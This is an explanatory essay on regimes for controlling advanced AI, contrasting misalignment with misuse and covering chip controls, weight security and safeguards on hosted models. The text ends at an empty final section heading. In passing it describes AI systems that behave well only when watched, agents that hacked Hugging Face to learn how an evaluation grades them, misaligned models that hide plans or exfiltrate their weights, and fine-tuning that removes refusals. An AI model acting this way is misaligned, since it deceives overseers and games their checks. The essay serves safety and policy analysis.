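# Controlling advanced AI when the danger may come from careful developers or from malicious users

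## The two dangers and the two kinds of control

Rules for controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can target two dangers. One is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, even though they tried to prevent it. The other is misuse, in which a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to cause serious harm. They call for different controls, and a rule that works well against one can do very little about the other.

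The first danger is misalignment. In one scenario, a company with good intentions trains a model to do scientific research. The model passes its tests, and the company runs thousands of copies on its own computers. But during training the model picked up an aim that nobody chose, and it learned to behave well whenever someone might notice. By the time the engineers find out, they can no longer correct or stop the system, an outcome called loss of control. Better security would not have prevented this, because no criminal was involved and nothing was stolen. Limits on what the company trained, or on what it let the model do before anyone understood it, might have. Such limits "bind the frontier", meaning that they restrict what the leading developers may train or use, whatever their intentions.

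Now suppose the model does exactly what its user asks. A group that wants to start an epidemic gets hold of it, by theft or by posing as an ordinary customer, and asks for help at each step where the group would otherwise have got stuck. The developer's control over its own model is perfect, but harm results because of who else can use it. The direct remedy is denial to outsiders, also called nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear arms control. It means keeping chips, trained models, know-how or access from criminals, terrorists and hostile states while the leading developers carry on. Both kinds of control need a regime, which is a set of national or international rules with the means to check and enforce them.

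### What a frontier model is, and where a rule can take hold

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems that exist or are in training at a given time. Only a few companies or state projects, the leading developers, train such systems. Each system has at its core a model with a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for a given input. The weights start random. A training program then feeds the model enormous amounts of text, has it predict the next fragment, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In a later stage, the program rewards the model for useful answers, completed tasks and refusals of dangerous requests.

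Misalignment can arise because developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. The reward captures only part of what they want, and the training examples never cover every situation the model will meet. The model may therefore learn an aim that earned reward in training but leads to behaviour they don't want in other situations.

Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Developers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip doing a million billion operations a second would take about 190 years to finish. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that frontier training therefore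 needs many thousands of advanced chips. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) compares these chips to enriched uranium, because both are physical inputs that few can supply and that the end product requires. Either kind of control can make use of the chips. A regime might cap the compute that a leading developer puts into one model, or it might keep the chips away from a hostile state.

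The finished model is much harder to control because it is a file. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the owner may not notice because the original stays in place. Running a copy takes far less compute than training the model did, and the developer cannot turn the copy off because it needs no connection to them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run, and these are called open-weight models. Klyman and Piliero argue that very little can prevent a model's spread once its weights are published. The refusals trained into it are weak protection, since a short, inexpensive round of further training (fine-tuning) removes them. A court can punish someone for using a copy and a website can take the file down, but nobody can confirm that every copy is gone.

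Internal use means that a developer runs its own model inside the company, before or without releasing it, for instance to write code or help build the next model. Release means that people outside the company can use the model. If they use it through a website, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and the developer can watch for suspicious requests, block a customer or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this if the weights are open.

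The difference matters because the two dangers begin at different times. A misaligned model can do harm from the first day of internal use, or even during training if the developer has connected it to other systems. Outsiders cannot misuse the model until they have access to it or a copy of the weights, though an employee could misuse it earlier. A rule that takes effect at release may be in time to prevent misuse by outsiders, but it is too late to prevent harm from a misaligned model during training or internal use.

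### Where the contrast comes from

In December 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit that promised to make its work available to everyone. An interviewer asked whether this would also empower "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs, used by many people, would keep the occasional bad actor in check, and that one AI far more powerful than anything else was the greater danger.

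The blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, objected that everyone in the exchange took for granted that someone would be able to use such an AI. He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will join him and give him an advantage, but if he publishes what they find, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it without testing.

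Alexander thinks the right policy depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, many people end up with AIs of roughly equal strength, and openness stops any one owner from gaining too much power. But openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace of development, which is dangerous if progress is fast and control is hard. He concedes that if an AI quickly outgrows the US military and yet stays obedient, Dr. Evil is a real worry and nobody should hand him the research. He thus presents keeping research from outsiders as the policy for a world in which AI can be controlled.

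Alexander thought the case for openness was weak because he weighed human extinction against monopoly, inequality and companies that outgrow their governments. He left out the danger that a small group could use an obedient, only moderately capable AI to build a weapon. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI. It also challenges Altman's answer, which works only if the many defenders can stop the few attackers. Barnett and Scher doubt that they can stop attacks with biological weapons, which seem much easier to make than to defend against.

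By 2019 it had become common to sort AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticized both categories for covering only the last step before the harm. The misuse category directs policymakers to a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, and the accident category to an engineer's patience, competence or caution. When an Uber self-driving car was in a fatal crash in 2018, for example, commentators blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

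Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue from what they call the structural perspective that in many situations the risk stays about the same after one agent changes its behaviour, because the incentives are unchanged. This makes it hard to rely on the good intentions of leading developers. A careful company under competitive pressure may take shortcuts it would rather avoid, and if it refuses, a rival may take them instead. A rule for frontier AI developers therefore has to cover all the leading companies rather than rely on one company's promise.

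Negligence fits badly into the division between accident and misuse. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took it to mean that perhaps most extinction risk comes from events that nobody intends but someone's negligence causes. Barnett and Scher class incautious actors under misuse. For choosing a regime, it seems more useful to ask whose conduct a rule would have to change. By that test, a negligent leading developer is a reason to restrict frontier developers, even if "well-meaning" is a slightly generous description of it.

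### Why access matters for one danger and hardly for the other

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines which forms of openness are desirable. In 2019 he published a more general scheme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which sorts the kinds of technology that would devastate civilisation by default according to how the disaster comes about.

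Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability is a weapon that is easy to make. If a nuclear bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery, almost nobody would have wanted to set one off, but a few people would have, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. The expected number of willing users is their share of the population multiplied by the number of people who can get the weapon. At one in a million, 8 billion people with access would include about 8,000 willing users. If only 10,000 people picked at random had access, the expected number would be 0.01, or about a 1% chance of even one willing user. Screening those people would lower that chance, and attackers who stole access would raise it.

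But half-measures reduce the risk surprisingly little. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within several factors of ten, how many attackers a catastrophe would take. In the simplest version, the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, between one attacker and the million who now exist. Halving the million then cuts the risk by log₁₀ 2 ÷ 6, or about 5 per cent, and it takes a thousandfold reduction to cut the risk in half. The same arithmetic applies to cutting the number of people with access, so denying access has to be very thorough to reduce the risk much.

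Type-0 covers technologies with a hidden risk that leads by default to devastation nobody intended. Bostrom's example is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but got 15 because they wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. The Manhattan Project had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If the mistake had been in that calculation instead, a single competent team would have ended human history, and restricting who else had the bomb would not have prevented it.

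By Bostrom's definitions, much of the danger from misalignment is Type-2a, although it looks like Type-0. In a Type-2a case, powerful actors face incentives to do something that may devastate civilisation. Bostrom's category includes builders who know of a 1 per cent chance of disaster and would like to wait ten years to study it, but go ahead because a rival may not wait. The leading developers know about misalignment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) focuses its strategy on misalignment and misuse. If such a developer goes ahead for fear of rivals, the failure is one of coordination, and more caution by one company may not help.

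Bostrom's remedy for Type-1 is policing good enough to stop an attacker in advance, and for Type-2a it is global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement. Some cases need both, because states may refuse to police what their own citizens do. He does not claim that these remedies are worth their risks. The surveillance this policing requires could protect despots from rebellion, and a captured world government might never allow a better one to replace it.

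### From two dangers to a choice of regime

Advice about what to do now splits the same way. Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, describes two frames for thinking about AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building it too hastily, so the major powers should cooperate and take their time. In the "competition" frame, the outcome depends on which government or company builds it first, so one should help the better ones hurry. The competition frame is broader than keeping the technology from outsiders, but both rest on the assumption that whoever holds the technology can control it.

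Karnofsky took both frames seriously but feared that people would overrate competition. He thought that beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a disaster that would hit everyone, that people are too sure who the good guys are, and that speeding up a favoured project tends to be lucrative. He saw the difficulty of alignment, or getting AI to do what its developers intend, as the main open question. An informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk did little to answer it, as some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5 per cent and others put it above 95 per cent.

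A year later, Karnofsky (2022) tried to combine the frames in *Racing through a minefield*. He hopes that cautious developers and governments can move slowly enough to avoid causing a catastrophe themselves but fast enough to contain incautious actors. His measures include deals to avoid races, security against the theft of model weights, and worldwide monitoring for dangerous projects. Some of these restrict frontier developers, while others keep other actors from reaching the frontier. He admits that commercial incentives alone would not bring these measures about.

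Working on one danger at a time can also be unsafe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches need not. An AI that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. The fear behind OpenAI's original promise also remains. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns against restricting advanced AI to "the blessed few" and calls for narrow rules against specific, measurable risks. That objection applies most directly to denying outsiders access, but a limit on frontier training could also leave power with whoever already has the strongest models.

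Anyone choosing a regime therefore has to work out what each danger requires, including whether a rule should follow the newest systems or a fixed level of ability. They also have to check their answer against events such as the incidents of 2026. It is harder to tell whether a single regime can meet both sets of requirements, or whether protecting against one danger must weaken protection against the other.

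## Describing the danger precisely enough to choose a rule

The labels "misalignment" and "misuse" are too coarse for choosing a rule, because some disasters fit both and each label covers cases that need different measures. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes a businessman, Bob, who can buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His firm needs the system to thrive and will struggle otherwise. Bob suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping certain 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

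This sounds like misalignment because the strange values that win are the AI's, but it also sounds like misuse because Bob knowingly chose this future. The legislators who left the choice to him may simply have made a mistake. Grace thinks an economy could quite naturally destroy the future this way. Neither label helps in choosing a remedy. Screening customers for terrorists wouldn't stop Bob, and the developer's product already did what he paid for. A rule that helped would probably have to limit how much property and influence such systems can accumulate, whoever owns them.

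In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind sorts risks more finely, by who has bad intent, if anyone does. The categories are misuse, where the user is the adversary; misalignment, where the AI is; mistakes, where an AI causes harm without knowing it; and structural risks, which no change to a single person or system would have prevented. The company admits that they overlap, since a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its weights. Its definition of misuse also leaves a gap, because it covers only uses that go against the developer's intent. A government that builds an AI for attacks and then uses it as planned has not misused it under this definition.

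### Five questions

MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the guide to a database of AI risks, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether they intended the outcome, and whether it came before or after deployment. Someone choosing a rule needs roughly the same information, plus two facts about how the danger develops:

1. Who takes the dangerous step?
2. Do they want the harm, and so evade oversight, or would they accept help in avoiding it?
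3. Does harm first become possible in training and internal use, or only on release or theft?
4. Does the danger sit at the moving frontier or at a fixed level of ability?
5. Can people survive a first failure?

A rule would most obviously address whoever takes the dangerous step. If the AI takes it, the rule has to bind whoever trains or runs the AI, because the law can punish a developer or a customer but not a model. Often several people contribute. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments may contribute to a terrorist attack. The terrorist will ignore most rules, but a company that offers models for download probably won't, so rules against misuse may consist largely of duties for people who mean well.

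How a rule has to work depends on whether the people it governs will cooperate. Someone who wants to cause harm will lie on an application form or move to another country, so the rule must withhold something they need or catch them in time. A developer who fears the harm may let inspectors in, report near misses and adopt a better safety technique if offered one. Many people fall in between. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger says that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. A developer who accepts that risk would welcome free help but resist a delay that would make it lose its lead. Voluntary standards are unlikely to restrain such a developer, though inspections with penalties might.

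A misaligned AI may not cooperate even when its developer cooperates fully. Google DeepMind therefore borrows from computer security and treats the AI as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring it constantly.

To prevent harm, a rule has to take effect by the time the harm becomes possible. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, the AI safety community largely saw a failure of alignment, while security practitioners saw a company that had skipped basic precautions. Under either explanation, a rule that applied only once a model was released would have come too late.

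Two members of the US Congress, Trahan and Obernolte, want to start earlier. They have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes reporting on the risks of internal use and a new emergency shutdown authority. But the blogger thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill does not require developers to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level. A regulator could therefore learn about a danger during internal use and have no such standard to enforce.

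### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why it matters whether a rule follows the newest systems or a set level of ability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once a developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls dramatically. A policy with a frontier target applies to the largest and most expensive systems of the moment, while a policy with a fixed-capability target applies to one level of ability, however cheaply someone can now get it.

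Her example of a frontier target is learning how fast developers are approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as people. A government can do that by watching the few systems that use the most compute. Her example of a fixed-capability target is the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. The novice needs only a model that is good enough for the task, even if it isn't the best in the world.

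The two targets require a compute threshold to move in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model with the smallpox ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. It would take about 10²⁵ FLOP after two years and about 1.4 × 10²³ after six. A licensing rule for models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more would cover the first such model and miss the later ones. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to license more and more companies, universities and eventually hobbyists, most of whom have no interest in smallpox. A threshold meant to follow the frontier has to rise instead, so that only a handful of developers stay above it.

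Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors only have to track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls become both more invasive and less effective. The same measure can therefore be sensible for one target and hopeless for the other. Export controls on chips can reduce the number of players able to build a frontier training cluster, which may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but they can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

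How quickly a dangerous ability spreads to a group depends partly on the computing power the group can afford. Toner says it often takes only a couple of years for an ability that needed a world-class cluster to run on a high-end gaming chip. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, says open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones. The largest of these models need much more than a gaming chip, so the delay of a few months is the relevant one for a group that can afford to rent a few servers.

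Toner concludes that trying indefinitely to keep misusable AI from spreading would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She would rather use the delay before it spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences. Some people answer that the frontier matters most even for misuse, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. She accepts that this works to some extent in some cases, but treats it as one part of building defences.

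She exempts AI takeover, in which AI models themselves seize control, from her argument against nonproliferation. People have long experience with new tools in bad hands and have usually adapted, but they have none with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that they would adapt to those. She also exempts anything with a frontier target.

This exemption matters because advocates of nonproliferation may name the wrong danger. When Toner presses them, many turn out to fear takeover at least as much as misuse, and to want a delay of a year or two. She suspects they talk about hackers and bioterrorists because those threats sound more respectable. Their listeners then hear a proposal for permanent, invasive controls and reject it.

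However, the danger of takeover eventually extends beyond the frontier. If a certain level of ability is enough for a misaligned AI to escape human control, the cost of reaching that level will fall too, and less careful developers will get there later. Limits on the frontier provide time to learn how to align such systems or defend against them. If nobody uses that time, the regime will end up with a fixed-capability problem.

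### Whether there is a second chance

If people can survive a first failure, they can learn from it. Governments can collect incident reports, make companies pay damages and tighten the rules afterwards. AI as Normal Technology argues that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and liability suits an incident like the Hugging Face hack. But it requires a working court and a company able to pay, so it offers little protection against a pandemic that kills millions or a permanent loss of control. Rules for those dangers have to require evidence of safety in advance.

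That evidence is hard to get. Google DeepMind describes an "evidence dilemma" in which developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them. In its strategy, the company assumes that general abilities will not jump far ahead without a large increase in compute or research effort. If that is right, smaller failures may give some warning of larger ones. But the company does not assume that progress will be slow in calendar time. If AI automates much of the research, the warning might come too late for a legislature to act.

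Knowing whether a danger comes from misalignment or misuse isn't enough to tell whether a failure would leave time to adopt a better rule. A misaligned agent that deletes a firm's files causes a survivable failure, while a terrorist's engineered virus might not leave that time.

### Five cases on the border

The table applies the questions to five cases that the two labels handle badly. The right-hand column gives the control that fits the answers.

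| Case | Who takes the step, and do they want the harm? | When harm becomes possible | Target | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state races and loses control of its own AI | The state; it wants power, not this harm | Training and internal use | Frontier | Verified limits on frontier training; chip denial as a fallback |
| A careless user runs an open-weight agent | The user; no | Release | Fixed ability | Tests and safe defaults before publication; liability |
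| A thief copies a model's weights | The thief; usually yes | Theft | Fixed ability | Security duties for the developer |
| An insider misuses a leading developer's model | The insider; yes | Internal use | Frontier | Restrictions and outside checks on internal use |
| A user orders an AI to cause harm autonomously | The user; yes | Release or theft | Fixed ability | Refusals, vetted access and monitoring; no open release of dangerous models |

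Nonproliferation is meant to stop actors like the hostile state, so denial seems to fit, but such a state could also cause an accident. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rob Bensinger classes a would-be dictator who fails at alignment under accidents. What the dictator wanted makes no difference if he can't get the AI to do it. A state's intentions still matter somewhat to the choice of rule, because a state that hopes to gain power will hide its project and resist limits. But it also has a selfish reason to avoid losing control, so it might accept safety techniques, or limits that bind its rivals too. Toner thinks technical features built into chips could help verify an agreement between the United States and China, although they need much more work. Withholding chips may keep a state from reaching the frontier, but it doesn't make the AI safer if the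 state gets there anyway.

The danger from careless users calls for much less drastic measures. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) mentions a shopping agent that does not understand the consequences of its actions and exceeds the authority its user meant to give it. In Google DeepMind's more serious example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns it out. The company expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and introducing the system in stages, to reduce such risks greatly. If the model's weights will be open, the developer has to do its share of this work before publishing them. Careless users usually have no reason to remove safeguards, so even safeguards that would barely slow a criminal can be useful.

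The risk of stolen weights calls for denying outsiders access, but a well-meaning leading developer has to do the work. Google DeepMind wants to limit how many people can access the weights without anyone else's approval, and to have staff work with the model through interfaces that its engineers can secure. The same precautions would make it harder for a misaligned AI to send out a copy of itself. They have to work the first time, because a thief can post the weights online. Once the weights are public, Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

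Security against outsiders does little to stop insiders, who already have access. An engineer who secretly uses the company's model for a crime acts against the developer's intent, so Google DeepMind's definition of misuse covers the case. It is less clear whether the definition covers a chief executive, whose wishes may count as the developer's intent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if several people have access to an AGI that obeys them, any one of them could try to use it to subjugate everyone else. Internal logs and approvals only help if the person under suspicion can't overrule them, so outside checks are necessary. The possibility that insiders seize power also complicates the choice between regimes.

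Protection against a user who orders an AI to cause harm depends largely on where the model runs. *AI Agents and the Law* expects that alignment training will often lead the AI to refuse. If the model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can back up these refusals with monitoring. Neither protection holds for models with open weights. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls the safeguards of such models "effectively meaningless". The remaining options are to withhold the weights of models with the dangerous ability and to prepare defences for when others develop it.

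### The objection that AI agents erase the distinction

Once that user has given the order, the agent carries on by itself, and from outside it may look just like an agent that chose the harmful aim on its own. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) takes this as a reason to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argues that asking who is using an AI makes sense while AIs are tools, but that as they become agents, misuse will mostly consist of telling an AI to go and do something, and will differ from misalignment only at the very beginning.

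He says developers need much the same equipment to monitor an AI as to monitor its users. He also compares an AI that behaves well until it switches to a different aim with one that has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted, because certain inputs radically change the behaviour of both. Similarly, he compares an AI that sends another a secret message to make it do something bad with a person who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards.

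Ngo also thinks the labels mislead policymakers, because the size of the actor often matters more. If terrorists are the likeliest builders of bioweapons, open-weight models look very dangerous. But military programmes probably build most of the worst bioweapons, and a state will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes weights. Open models might even be desirable against such a state because they help defenders. The danger from misalignment also depends on the actor's size, since a misaligned AI on one server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military uses everywhere.

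He proposes the term "misaligned coalitions" for groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, such as terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. In most cases, he says, nobody needs to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. Small coalitions are a danger if AI is decentralised, and large ones are a danger if it is centralised. He wants a single approach to both so that AI safety does not split into two political camps.

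Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, reaches a similar position. It finds little evidence that agents act of their own volition and points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

Misuse and misalignment differ in ways that affect control. A misused AI doesn't have to hide anything from its user. It can reason openly about how to cause the harm, and the user will help with whatever it can't do, for example by ordering materials and releasing a virus that it designed. A misaligned AI has to conceal its plan from the people who run it, and it has no willing human help unless it deceives or recruits someone. It therefore needs abilities that a misused AI doesn't need. Any general system capable of catastrophic misuse may eventually have those abilities too, but it's doubtful that they will all arrive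 at the same time, so a test for one danger can't replace a test for the other.

Even when the same monitoring tools are used against both dangers, they fail for different reasons. When a customer misuses a model on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to read the plan plainly in the logs. When someone runs a copy at home, nobody else sees the logs. With a misaligned model, the developer has every log but can't be sure that the reasoning in them is honest. More access to records would help against the person at home but do little about the dishonest model. The effect of a warning also depends on the source of the danger. Telling operators that their agent is breaking into a hospital's computers will usually make them stop it if they didn't intend the attack, but will tip them off if they did.

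The coalition idea has its own gaps. Neither the careless user nor a cult that wants everyone dead is trying to grab power. Bob's purchase was presumably legal. The word "illegitimate" is also hard to apply to a government that breaks none of its own laws.

Ngo seems right about what to do once a harmful agent is loose. Someone has to find it, cut off its access to computers and repair the damage, and it matters little at first whose idea the attack was. His point about size also matters, because denying outsiders access won't stop a state that can train its own model. But before an attack, the regime's designers need to know whether the people running the AI would stop it if they understood what it was doing. If they would, the regime should give them the means to find out what the AI is doing and enough time to act, and should restrain the competitors who make them hurry. If they wouldn't,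 the regime has to keep the AI from them for as long as possible and prepare for when that fails.

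## Controls for a world of malicious users and hostile states

Suppose for now that the leading developers can control their models, and the only danger is misuse by other people who get hold of them. Controls for this world must specify who is to be denied access. They must guard every route to the dangerous ability, because an attacker needs only one, and work against people who lie, set up front companies and move abroad. They should also leave trusted developers and their customers free to continue, since their own work is not the danger in this scenario.

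### Whom to keep out, and by which routes

A detailed plan of this kind comes from Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. For rival superpowers they rely on deterrence, with each side threatening to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, and they even hope that China will help keep chips away from terrorists. The precedent is the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed.

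US chip rules instead deny chips to companies based on where they are headquartered, and China is the main target. That criterion would cover a Shanghai firm that makes translation software, which is not a rogue actor, but not a terrorist cell in Hamburg. Someone who says that a control regime "keeps AI out of the wrong hands" could therefore mean either rogue actors or companies headquartered in China.

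Terrorist groups and hostile states need different controls. A terrorist group has few people and little money, but it may want mass death and have nothing others can threaten in return. A hostile state has spies, engineers, a large budget and time to wait. It also has cities and an economy to lose, which gives it more reason to avoid starting an epidemic. Terrorists need a model with only one dangerous ability, whereas a state that wants military power may need models close to the frontier.

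A hostile state or a terrorist group could buy or smuggle chips to train a model, or rent chips in someone else's data centre. It could also steal a model's weights or download published ones. If it learned a developer's methods from an employee, it could train a model with less compute. It could also query a model that a developer hosts. A state has reason to use all of these routes. A terrorist group could not afford to train a frontier model even if chips were on open sale, so it would probably query a hosted model or download an open one. Controls that focus only on chips therefore leave open the routes that terrorists are most likely to take.

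### Compute security

Hendrycks and his co-authors divide nonproliferation into compute security, information security and AI security. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping rogue actors from getting them. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every later sale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips on the racks with the declared inventory. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits, and satellites would search for undeclared data centres. Disposal of broken chips would need supervision, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as broken and sell them.

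New firmware, the software closest to the hardware, might also let a chip prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several known places. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from less than about 300 kilometres away. A smuggler could make a chip look further away by delaying its answer, but he couldn't make it look nearer. The firmware could shut a chip down if it was in the wrong country, or if the supplier didn't renew a cryptographic permit. It could also block connections to chips outside an approved list, which would make it harder to build a secret training cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but they still want export controls as well.

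They argue for concentrating on chips because the compute that went into a model has a correlation of over 95 per cent with its score on standard benchmarks. They conclude that limits on compute substantially limit what rogue actors can do. That conclusion is reasonable for a state trying to train a rival to the best models, but much weaker for terrorists. Models trained with more compute tend to do better, but the compute needed for any given score could still fall steeply. Besides, a group that downloads a finished model only needs enough chips to run it.

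### Information security, and how much of it

The second pillar protects the weights and the research ideas behind them. The plan starts with ordinary precautions, such as two-factor authentication and giving access to the weights only to staff who need it. It also addresses risks from staff. Officials in a hostile country may pressure a researcher who is visiting family there before letting them leave, and an employee may leak a model because they believe everyone should have it. The plan calls for companies to be able to vet applicants more thoroughly, and for governments to share what they know about hackers' methods and about staff whom other developers fired for being serious security risks.

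How much security a developer needs depends on who might try to steal its model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defines five security levels. Each level describes a system that could probably stop attacks of a certain size.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
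|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading cyber power in a standard operation | A hundred professionals, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable cyber powers in a top-priority operation | A thousand professionals, several years, up to $1 billion |

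Attackers' budgets rise a thousandfold between SL3 and SL5, so a developer's ability to stop a gang is little evidence that it can stop a major intelligence service. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, which is closest to SL3. They call security against a superpower implausible because it could take years of extreme effort and would drive away many of the people who build the models. They say that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance.

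Accepting SL3 is a coherent choice for someone who mainly fears terrorists, but it depends on what a superpower would do with stolen weights. The state might guard the model less well than its original owner did, or its companies might learn from the model and publish their next one. Either way, terrorists could gain the model's abilities without breaking into anything. Anyone who also wants to keep the model from China can't accept SL3 and has to pay for the higher levels.

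The authors worry more about publication than about theft by a rival state, because published weights reach terrorists, who are far more likely than states to make bioweapons. They propose an international "red line" against publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists, using the Biological Weapons Convention as a guide. The agreement would have to include every country that can train such a model, because terrorists anywhere could download weights published by a company in a country that hadn't joined.

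### Safeguards on hosted models

The paper's "AI security" pillar, which Toner calls "AI safeguards", applies when the outsider is a customer. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Filters check what the user types and what the model answers. "Circuit breakers" inside the model interrupt it when its internal activity looks like work on weapons. Staff watch for suspicious accounts. Customers who want help with sensitive biology have to prove who they are, which is a form of vetted access.

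The paper argues for stacking these measures because each has different weaknesses. If five layers each independently missed one dangerous request in five, only about one in 3,000 would get past them all. But the misses may not be independent. A user who presents weapons work as vaccine research might fool the filter, the refusal training and the person checking the account with the same story. An attacker can also split a plan into harmless-looking questions and put them to several companies.

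Even so, these safeguards are well suited to stopping a small group. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded. A group that needs that many attempts gives the developer many chances to notice and close its account, and identity checks make it harder to open another. A state can get past these measures more easily because it can found a real company with real employees. They suggest keeping safeguards on new anonymous accounts but removing them for enterprise customers, and such a company could qualify as one.

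To hold developers accountable, the paper recommends mandatory government testing of their safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. It also recommends liability over licences. A developer whose model helped someone build a weapon of mass destruction would be presumed partly responsible unless it could show otherwise. This gives developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards without waiting for a regulator to update a checklist, but it does nothing to control a model whose weights are already public.

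### The American chip rule of November 2026

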